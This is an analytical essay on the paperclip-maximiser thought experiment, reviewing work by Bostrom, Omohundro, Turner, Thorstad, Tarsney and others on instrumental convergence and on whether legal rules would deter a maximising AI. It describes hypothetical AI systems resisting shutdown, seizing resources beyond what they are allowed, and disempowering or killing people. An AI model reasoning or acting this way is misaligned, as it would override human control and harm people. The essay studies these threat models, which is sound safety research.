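# Paperclip-maximiser reasoning: resources, property, mass harm and what legal rules change

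## The paperclip maximiser and the argument in five premises

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial agent whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent has no grudge against people, but it has no reason to spare them, because its aim doesn't mention them and their bodies and belongings are made of matter that could become paperclips or paperclip machinery. Writers on AI safety use the example to ask what a very capable agent would do with a goal that sounds harmless. It would seem to have a use for property, since property helps with making things, and it would seem to disregard a law against killing people if killing them led to more paperclips. Both conclusions depend on premises that people usually leave unstated, and some of those premises are much easier to defend than others.

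### Where the example comes from

In an older version of the story, the machine has a mathematical goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The attribution is second-hand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, take it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, while a wiki entry, *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, says only that the idea, in slightly different words, "possibly" originates with Minsky. In the wiki's version, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing humanity in the process.

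The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first uses the example to argue that such an intellect need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something quite arbitrary, such as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses the example to show how a project might go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

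Bostrom offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. He describes his paper as a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas" and ends it by suggesting that people should build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, which would be odd advice if he expected this outcome. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional weight compared with a goal like curing cancer.

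That wiki credits Bostrom with the first description. A later version of the entry, also called *Paperclip maximizer*, credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had mentioned the idea on a mailing list, and adds that he meant a different lesson by it. In Bostrom's account the designers specify the wrong goal, whereas in Yudkowsky's they aim at some other goal and the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks random to a human. The difference hardly matters for the questions about property and law, because either way there is now an agent with a strange goal and a lot of ability.

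Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, moved the discussion from one odd goal to nearly all goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that systems with harmless goals will still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. (The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and later authors cite it by that year.) His example is a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says the robot would try to stop people unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He explains that it would steal because more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals, and "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them.

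In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) then stated the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have making paperclips as its final goal, and instrumental convergence would let us predict part of its behaviour.

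### Goals, expected value and maximisers

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. People usually buy plane tickets, for example, because they want to be somewhere else, not because they enjoy buying them. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, uses this example to correct a common misreading of Omohundro's word "drives". The agent needs no separate urge to gather resources. It gathers them if and only if the plan that produces the most paperclips includes gathering them. A separate desire for resources would get in the way, since the agent might then keep its iron instead of making it into paperclips.

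The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the agent can either buy wire and make 1,000 paperclips for certain, or seize a neighbour's factory, with a 60% chance of ending up with 2,000 paperclips and a 40% chance of ending up with none. The expected value of buying wire is 1,000 paperclips, and that of seizing the factory is 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,200.

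A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected achievement of its final goal, and to which nothing else matters. So it seizes the factory. A person might prefer the certain thousand, and a person might also think of the neighbour, who appears nowhere in the sum. In symbols, where $\pi$ is an option (or a whole plan), $o$ a possible outcome and $U(o)$ the number of paperclips in that outcome, the agent chooses

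$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o).$$

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky refines the scoring by weighting each paperclip by the number of seconds it lasts, which gives the agent a reason to guard old paperclips as well as make new ones. He also points out that the agent need not be all-knowing and may overlook options or misjudge outcomes. When it has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it only has to prefer the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

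### The five premises

The argument uses five more terms. Resources are anything that widens what an agent can do, including matter, energy, computing power, money and technology. Ownership is a legal right, enforced by courts and police, to use a thing and exclude others from it. Control is the practical ability to decide how a thing is used, whether or not the law recognises it. A mass-harm option is a course of action that kills or disempowers very many people, either as a means or as a side effect. A legal ban is a law that forbids a named act and imposes a sanction, meaning a loss, on anyone caught doing it.

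The argument then runs as follows.

1. The agent ranks its options only by the expected achievement of its final goal.
2. More resources raise that achievement for almost any final goal.
3. Ownership is one way to gain and keep resources.
4. In some circumstances a mass-harm option yields or secures more than any peaceful option does.
5. A legal ban has no weight of its own for the agent and counts only through its consequences.

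It follows that a legal ban changes the agent's choice only if it changes the consequences enough, or makes the option unavailable.

The argument depends most on the premise about ranking, which concerns the kind of agent under discussion. Bostrom's 2003 paper says the reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and often no identifiable top goal. It applies to a superintelligence if it has a definite goal structure with one goal at the top. Omohundro thinks capable systems will drift towards this design anyway, because an agent that departs from it can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel, and other agents can learn to profit from the habit. A system able to rewrite itself would try to remove such weaknesses before anyone found them.

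Not everyone accepts this. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes in his proofs that the agent maximises expected utility, but he calls the assumption substantive and says he is sceptical of the argument from exploitation. His caution seems right, because although the premise is true of a maximiser by definition, the thought experiment cannot settle whether any machine is or will become one.

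The premise about resources needs the word "almost" because it has exceptions. In Arbital's terms, gathering resources is convergent if, for most goals, no plan that forgoes them does better. Showing that a strategy beats doing nothing is not enough, since a $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Arbital holds that the claim passes this test as a default, with exceptions. An agent would take only what the job required if its goal included a penalty for its impact on the world and it had only tasks it could finish with bounded effort in a bounded region.

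A modest-sounding goal does not by itself create the exception. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, and it would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and no other action scored higher. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the related claim about power but doubts how useful it is for prediction, and he names two other philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, who are more sceptical. These disputes depend on formal models that need separate treatment.

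The premise about ownership is comparatively modest. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, says that his chess robot would benefit from money for chess books and chess tutors. The LessWrong Wiki describes a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability that earns money to buy paperclips. Buying makes sense for an agent at that level because people can stop it from taking things. Neither example implies that the agent values being an owner. Arbital considers "trade with humans and obey property rights" as a candidate for a convergent strategy but rejects it for a very powerful maximiser, because expanding without regard to human law would produce more paperclips. The premise therefore supports only the claim that the agent wants ownership where ownership is the best available way to gain control.

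The premise about mass harm applies only "in some circumstances". Bostrom's example is an agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. If people arranged matters so that its best plan was to promote human welfare, it would behave well. But if it expected more decimals from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom notes that humans are possible threats to its plans and are certainly physical resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar result in a mathematical model, in which agents trade and cooperate only so long as this gains them more than taking things by force or other means.

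They also list people who disagree. Waser and Hall have argued that the gains from cooperation and trade push intelligent systems towards ethical conduct, and Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. These replies dispute how often the circumstances arise. To refute the premise, they would have to show that the circumstances never arise for any capable agent, which would be hard to do. But the premise by itself gives no probability, so someone can accept it and still think the danger is remote.

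The premise about legal bans nearly follows from the premise about ranking, although it looks like the controversial one. If the agent ranks options only by expected paperclips, illegality can affect the ranking only through its predicted consequences, such as the police coming, the factory closing or suppliers refusing to sell wire. The premise doesn't follow completely because a final goal can include anything. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors, so superconducting cable is useless to it, however efficient. Similarly, an agent whose final goal was "paperclips made lawfully" would count illegality itself as a failure. The premise therefore holds for agents whose final goals don't include anything about law, such as the standard paperclip maximiser.

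The premises support a much weaker conclusion than the one people often draw, that "no rule would make any difference to it". Bostrom remarks in passing that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for humans in contemporary societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of whatever else they want. Hardly anyone values filing for its own sake, but the law still gets people to do it, and it can influence a maximiser in the same way. In the example with the wire and the factory, a legal ban that cut the expected yield of the seizure by more than 200 paperclips would make the agent buy wire instead. The premises do not determine how large the cut would have to be to deter an agent that could gain a planet.

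### What "a rule" can mean

Another reason to distrust the slogan is that the phrase "a rule it is given" covers several things. The rule "do not seize factories" could be a statute, a sentence typed to the agent, or a filter inside the agent's decision procedure, and each of these affects the agent at a different point.

A law enforced from outside acts on the agent's surroundings. Police and courts change what is likely to happen after a seizure, $P(o \mid \pi)$ in the formula, and a strong enough guard at the factory gate makes seizure impossible. The agent's way of ranking stays the same, so if enforcement ends, the agent returns to its old choice.

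An instruction in words gives the agent information, and its effect depends on how the agent's builders made it. A pure paperclip maximiser that reads "do not seize factories" learns that the writer objects and may try to switch it off. That could change its plans a good deal, though perhaps only by making it more discreet. If the builders have successfully made an agent follow instructions, the same sentence may be enough to stop it from seizing factories. But following instructions is then part of its final goal or its way of choosing, so it is no longer the agent in the thought experiment.

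A side constraint is a rule that excludes an option no matter how much the agent would gain from it. The agent discards every plan that breaks the rule, then ranks the rest. It rejects the seizure whether the seizure would yield 1,200 paperclips or 12 million, because it never compares that figure with the 1,000 from buying wire. A penalty for breaking the rule is weaker because it subtracts only a finite amount from a plan's score, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

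The premise about legal bans concerns only law that others enforce on the agent. It gives no reason to think that a side constraint within the agent would fail. An agent with such a constraint is, strictly speaking, not a maximiser, since its choices depend on something besides paperclips. It is harder to say whether anyone can write a constraint that covers everything its author intended. Arbital warns that when programmers patch an agent's goal to rule out one bad behaviour, the agent may then prefer the most similar behaviour that the patch does not cover.

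## Why more resources serve almost any goal

Early defenders of the claim that resources help with almost any final goal mostly offered examples. Since then, several researchers have tried to prove it, or something close to it. They describe a small artificial world mathematically, put an ideal agent in it, and work out what the agent would do under a wide range of goals. Their theorems are useful mainly because they make explicit the conditions the claim depends on. Most of the dispute is about how often those conditions hold outside the models.

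### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into $n$ regions. Region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and at each step the agent picks an action for it. The region's next state depends only on that action and its present state, so the regions are linked only through the agent's pool of resources. An action can use up resources or add to the pool, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on actions in another. Some actions are available only if the agent has the right resources to assign to them. Resources include technology, which lets the agent turn other resources into something more useful, and the fuel for a space journey, without which the agent's actions have no effect in distant regions.

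The agent eventually halts, and only the final state of the universe matters to it. Its utility is a sum over regions:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value whatever state the region is in. A paperclip maximiser would be indifferent in this sense to a region full of people, provided it could not make paperclips there. (If it could, it would take an interest in the region, which would hardly help the people.)

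The paper's key idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that may need some resources to start but permanently uses up none, and that yields something new along the way. The paper's example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. The paper then proves three theorems.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and some optimal plan leaves enough resources idle to carry out a cheap lunch there. Then at least one optimal plan takes something from region $i$. If that plan takes nothing from the region, the agent can add the cheap lunch to it. The lunch uses only idle resources and returns them, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. Because the agent is indifferent to what happens in region $i$, the new plan has the same score and is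 also optimal.

That is a weak result, because it allows a tie between taking and not taking. The next theorem breaks the tie.

**Theorem 2.** Let $u$ be the best score the agent can get outside region $i$ without any resources from it. Let $b$ be a plan for the other regions that runs on what a cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies. If the agent is indifferent to region $i$ and

$$U(b) > u,$$

then every optimal plan takes something from region $i$. A plan that takes nothing from the region can do no better than $u$ elsewhere, so it loses to $b$.

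**Theorem 3.** Now let the agent care about the region to some extent. Write $\Delta u_i$ for the difference in utility between the best and the worst state the region could be in. If

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i,$$

every optimal plan still takes something from region $i$. Even if the agent wrecks the region completely, it loses at most $\Delta u_i$, and the plan $b$ more than makes up for that.

The theorems depend on only two facts about the agent's goal: how much the agent cares about the region, and whether extra resources would raise its score elsewhere. This makes "almost any goal" fairly precise and also identifies the exceptions. An agent that can already achieve everything it wants has no use for extra resources. The theorems also don't apply if a region's inhabitants can make taking things use up more resources than those things are worth, because there is then no "cheap lunch" there.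 Critics who appeal to trade or to abundant resources elsewhere are trying to show that this is usually the case.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may look. The agent "takes something" if at least one of its actions in the region adds a resource to its pool, so taking a single barrel of oil would count. The theorems don't imply that the agent takes everything or that it uses force. Showing that it takes everything would require knowing more about the particular world.

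### Four bits of human territory

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe such a world, called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into X. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others.

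Suppose there are two regions with four bits each. The agent values only region A, which starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. People live in the other region, which starts as 1111, and they want it to stay that way. If the agent leaves them alone, it has to get its energy from its own region. The best it can do is burn two of its bits to set the other two to 1, which scores 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it has enough energy to set all four of its own to 1, which scores 4.

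In the notation above, $u = 2$ and $U(b) = 4$. By Theorem 3, the agent's concern for the human region cannot protect it if that concern is worth less than 2 points in total. The table gives the agent's best total score for each number of human bits it burns, when it values each human bit that is still 1 at 0, 0.4 or 0.6 points.

| Human bits burned | Worth 0 each | Worth 0.4 each | Worth 0.6 each |
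|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At 0.4 points per bit, the agent's concern for the region comes to 1.6 points, and the agent still burns the whole region. At 0.6 points per bit, it comes to 2.4 points, and the agent leaves the region alone. So a maximiser can care about people a fair amount, by giving their region a positive weight, and still treat them exactly as if it didn't care at all.

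The region is safe at 0.6 points only because the people want the same thing for it as the agent does. Suppose instead that their region starts as 0101 and they want it to stay that way. The agent's best plan is then to burn their two 0s and one of its own bits, and use the three units of energy to set its remaining bits to 1. It scores 3 for its own region and 1.2 for the two 1s it leaves in theirs, for a total of 4.2, compared with 3.2 if it leaves the people alone. Their region ends up as X1X1. In the Bit Universe generally, the agent burns nearly every bit in a region or sets it to 1, whether or not it values the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that this is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because they are complicated and independent of the agent's.

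More encouragingly, their example also shows that something the agent values only slightly can survive if the agent loses less by burning something else. Suppose the universe has only three bits. The first is a 1 worth one point. The second is a 0 that would be worth three points as a 1, and the third is a 0 that would be worth two. Without the third bit, the agent would burn the first to set the second. With it, the agent burns the third instead and keeps the first, for a total of four points. This doesn't protect anything to which the agent is wholly indifferent, since burning that loses no points at all.

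Benson-Tilsen and Soares make only modest claims about what their model proves about the world. They say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. Their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the physics of its universe, so the model can represent the agent's own destruction only in a makeshift way. It can include other agents only on the assumption that the maximiser has some general method for predicting the results of its actions among them. They also concede that the model is unsuited to working out when an agent of limited ability would start to behave like this. They claim only that if an ideal maximiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, a powerful enough approximation to one very likely would too, provided it could work out how. Tarsney adds that the division into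 regions, and the rules for how resources in one period produce resources in the next, are substantial assumptions, and that results which rest on them give only limited support to a claim about "a wide range of situations".

These criticisms are fair if the model is meant to prove that powerful AI systems will take our resources. They matter less for the paperclip argument, which assumes a maximiser. For such an agent, the model reduces a vague worry to two questions of fact: whether it would gain more resources than it used up in taking them, and whether the surplus would help it achieve its goal.

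### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an agent would do if we had no idea of its goal. They use Markov decision processes, the standard models in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI where a system learns from numerical rewards. Such a model has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent can take actions that lead, perhaps with some randomness, to other states. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number to represent the agent's goal. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient.

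Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense, and a person in handcuffs has little of it. To measure the power an agent has in a state $s$, they take the reward it could collect from there with an optimal policy, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, and average this over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

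The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into something like an average per step, so the result stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The paper's main example has a starting point with three one-way exits. One leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the right with two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The third leads to a room on the left, also with two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

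Suppose that the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent gets the same reward for ever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power there is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its power there is 2/3. In the left-hand room, the power of a very patient agent is between these, at 7/12. These figures match intuition, but they depend on how the rewards were drawn. If all the reward were certain to be in the shutdown state, that state would have the most power.

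Turner and colleagues therefore need a definition of "most reward functions" that doesn't depend on one distribution. They take a reward function and consider all its permutations, which are all the ways of assigning the same set of numbers to different states. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if at least as many permutations make it optimal, whichever reward function they start from.

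The example is small enough to hold such a vote by hand. It has eight states: the starting point, the shutdown state, an entrance to each room, and the two states in each room. There are 56 ways to give one state a reward of 3, another a reward of 2, and the rest nothing. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so that states it only passes through don't matter, going right is best in 22 cases, going left in 17, and shutting down in 11. In the other six, both rewards are in states where the agent can't remain, so its choice makes no difference. The agent avoids shutdown in most cases because shutdown is only one of several places it can end up.

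The general theorems have the same structure. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action tends to give the agent more power and, under some further conditions, tends to be optimal. This holds at any discount rate, but the symmetry it requires is hard to find in practice. A weaker symmetry is enough for an agent that maximises average reward, which tends to end up in larger sets of final states and to avoid any single state it could never leave. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

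Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. In their discussion section, they extrapolate from this result and conjecture that patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of others. The conjecture is reasonable, since resources usually widen an agent's options, but it is a mistake to cite the paper as proof that AI systems will grab resources.

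In an appendix to the paper, Turner and colleagues show that, contrary to common sense, gaining power is not always optimal, even if power means being able to achieve goals. In their counterexample, an agent can go north, where it can then reach any of three final states, or north-east, where it can reach only two of them. Going north gives it more power, with a score of 3/4 against 2/3. But for two of the three goals, north is a detour, and the agent does better to go straight to what it wants. This is the formal counterpart of Arbital's point about the plane ticket. Having more resources may never hurt, but getting them takes time, and an agent with a modest goal within reach may have no reason to bother.

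### Is "most goals" the right thing to count?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises two technical objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. (He also argues that seeking some power is a long way from seeking enough to disempower humanity, which is a separate matter.)

He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and by the same theorem most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. For example, if Dreamland has ten states and only one state carries a reward, ten of the possible placements of that reward favour Dreamland and two favour each room.

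Thorstad sees a dilemma for the theorem's defenders. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, we can easily remove the danger by telling our AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as similar and value them similarly, they have given up the counting method that produced the result about shutdown.

The sensible agent clearly seems to have the better argument. A paperclip maximiser would see that Dreamland's states contain no paperclips, whether there are ten or ten thousand of them, and stay out. The example therefore gives that agent little reason to choose shutdown or sheep-counting. But it does undermine the idea that we can learn about goals in general by counting permutations, because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. We could describe being switched off as one state or as a million states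 that differ in the position of a dust particle, and this choice shouldn't change our forecast. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the problem, noting that their use of "most" weights every permutation equally and that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

Thorstad also objects to that weighting. An agent whose reward function assigns 3 to shutdown and less to everything else will shut itself down. Most permutations of that function would have it do something else, but the agent maximises the function it has. The permutations could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of those other goals. Thorstad doubts this, and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a monster, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one. If blackmail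 and murder are added as options, at −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values put a crime at the top, but he is no more likely to commit one than before.

Turner and colleagues have a partial answer. They agree that we have prior information about the goals of AI systems, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they say it may still be hard to find a permutation that doesn't reward bad behaviour. If few goals are safe, it matters how many unsafe goals are close to them. Thorstad would reply that capable systems learn, and that a system with a decent grasp of morality and reasonable training data doesn't arrive at its goals by chance. Both positions depend on how training shapes goals, but the original model doesn't represent training.

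We can set the dispute aside for the paperclip maximiser because we know its goal from the thought experiment. We can ask directly whether more steel and energy would mean more paperclips, without asking what most agents would do. But the permutation objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend the reasoning to AI systems with unknown goals.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

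The theorems described so far concern optimal agents, but real, trained AI systems are seldom optimal at anything complicated. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. They also point out that, under their definition, an agent can count as having power that it couldn't possibly use. Someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, but we wouldn't say they have the power to win, because they don't know which number it is. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of power relative to the policies that an agent knows how to find.

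There have been two attempts to narrow the gap. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They require only that the decision-making process be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can change what it chooses. If there are more ways to redirect it towards keeping its options open than towards closing them, it will keep them open for most settings of the goal. Many procedures that fall short of perfect optimisation meet this condition, as does any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

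This shows that the tendency doesn't require perfection, but it still requires a goal that someone can supply. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function used to train them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why AI systems might come to treat human override as something to avoid, Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, which is a reason for caution in applying any of these theorems to them. The training process uses a reward signal to adjust a system. The system may come to pursue the reward, or something else that happened to go along with reward during training, or it may have no real goal.

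Krakovna and Kramar (2023) allow for this doubt in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal consistent with how it behaved in training, but not that this goal is the training reward. They call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

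Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and training never visited the states it can reach from there. Swapping the rewards of those states then doesn't change how well a goal fits the training. Say shutdown gives the agent a one-time reward of 50, while carrying on lets it keep returning to a state with a reward of 3, for a total of ten times that reward, or 30, after discounting. The agent shuts down because 50 is more than 30. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 3 and carrying on is worth 500, so the agent carries on. If there are $n$ states the agent can keep returning to, such swaps turn each goal that leads to shutdown into $n$ different goals that don't. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals related by these swaps therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

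The proof depends partly on how Krakovna and Kramar describe shutdown. In their model shutdown gives reward once, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues a shut-down agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward for ever. Neither is obviously the right way to represent a machine that has stopped running. Krakovna and Kramar also list several other simplifications, and the most doubtful is that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely. Thorstad's objection applies here too, because training may leave a goal about unfamiliar situations logically undetermined and still make some goals far more natural than others. Similarly, someone who has handled only small sums of money, always honestly, is not equally likely to be honest or crooked with large ones. *The Veto Variable* concludes, fairly it seems, that the result still relies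 on an idealisation, but one about compatibility with training instead of optimality.

Another assumption is that the new situation has no overlap with training. By their account, this was true of CoinRun, but it would be less true of a system trained on a large share of everything people have written.

### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney tries to state what is true in these theorems more simply. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. At any point, the agent's remaining choices let it bring about any one of a set of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Having more power means having a wider set of lotteries to choose from.

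He represents our ignorance of the agent's goal with a random utility function. His only assumptions about the probabilities of different goals are that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no range of utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

He then proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the wider position than the narrower one. The result is stronger if the wider position extends the narrower one in every direction, so that whatever the agent could do before, it can now shift a little more probability towards an outcome it likes. It then chooses the wider position with probability 1, and would even accept a small enough risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, because they help with whatever an agent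 is trying to do, though he admits that saying they help with everything takes a good deal of idealisation. Survival fits more easily, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, and it has other options besides.

One might object that this is true by definition. Gallow, who is sceptical about convergent power-seeking, has made a similar point about defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are elementary but thinks they are still informative, partly because they show that an agent would give up something else to gain power. The more serious problem is that real options are hardly ever related in this way. Taking a job brings in money but uses up the week. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so we have to decide which set is larger.

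Tarsney proves that there is often no answer to which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a 1/3 chance each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others with 1/6 each. If an agent finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one terrible (utility 0), its expected utility is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second, so it prefers the first. If it finds only one outcome perfect and the other three terrible, its expected utility is 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so it prefers the second. Nobody can say which position is more powerful without knowing which kind of agent is choosing. Tarsney's theorem is that no complete ranking of positions by power, however one defines power, can predict what agents with unknown goals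 will tend to choose.

A paperclip maximiser seems hard to please, because almost every outcome is close to worthless compared with a galaxy of paperclips. It would presumably value the means to reach the few enormously valuable outcomes more than insurance against bad ones. But we can only work this out because we know its goal, which is Tarsney's point.

The difficulty shrinks as the power on offer grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any maximiser, so we don't need to know what the agent wants. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly, so a position that comes close is nearly as attractive. If future AI systems have a good chance of reaching such a position, convergence predicts that most of those that maximise expected utility will be tempted to try, unless their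 prospects are already very good or the attempt would lose them too much expected utility. If they live in a crowded world like ours, where even the strongest cannot dominate and pursuing power is risky, the theory may predict very little about them.

So the premise about resources is weakest for predicting what a system of ordinary ability and unknown goals will do among many others, which is the prediction that would be most useful at present. It is stronger for an agent with a known and open-ended goal, like the paperclip maximiser, and for almost any agent that has a chance to take over. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he allows that an agent could have an aversion to seeking power. He also says that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

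He leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from someone else. It need not. Suppose several friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each then has absolute power over the pizza, but not at the others' expense. But where agents want different things and won't give way, one can get what it wants only if the others can't stop it, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent be trying to weaken them. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Tarsney have a theorem about when this happens.

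## When mass harm scores higher than peace

An agent can weaken other people without hurting them, for example by outbidding them for steel. But the paperclip argument also assumes that, in some circumstances, killing or disempowering very many people yields or secures more than any peaceful course does. Anyone can show that such circumstances are possible by inventing payoffs that produce them. It is harder to say how likely the agent would have to be to succeed, and whether trade, plentiful resources or the agent's own caution would usually make peace the better choice.

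### Three routes to mass harm

An agent with no interest in anyone's death can cause mass harm as a side effect of taking resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a system told to cure cancer that builds more and more robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. They also estimate the energy available at the Earth's surface: around ten million joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day, and around a hundred million joules of chemical energy in the plants and other living matter on an average square metre.

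People might also obstruct the agent by switching it off, changing its goal, or building a rival that competes with it for matter and energy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 paper on how trained systems could acquire harmful goals, quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which implies that even an agent with a simple task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The agent therefore has a motive to make people powerless even if they own nothing it could use. This motive depends on people being a threat, so an agent that nobody could stop would have no reason to remove them for its own safety, though it might still want their land.

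Finally, the agent could threaten mass harm to extract concessions. This works only if people are alive and have something to hand over, and the agent does best if it never has to carry out the threat.

Tarsney points out that an agent could gain great power without a catastrophe and cause one later by achieving its final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. One might also consider it catastrophic in itself for humanity to lose control of its future, even if nobody died.

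### How good the odds must be

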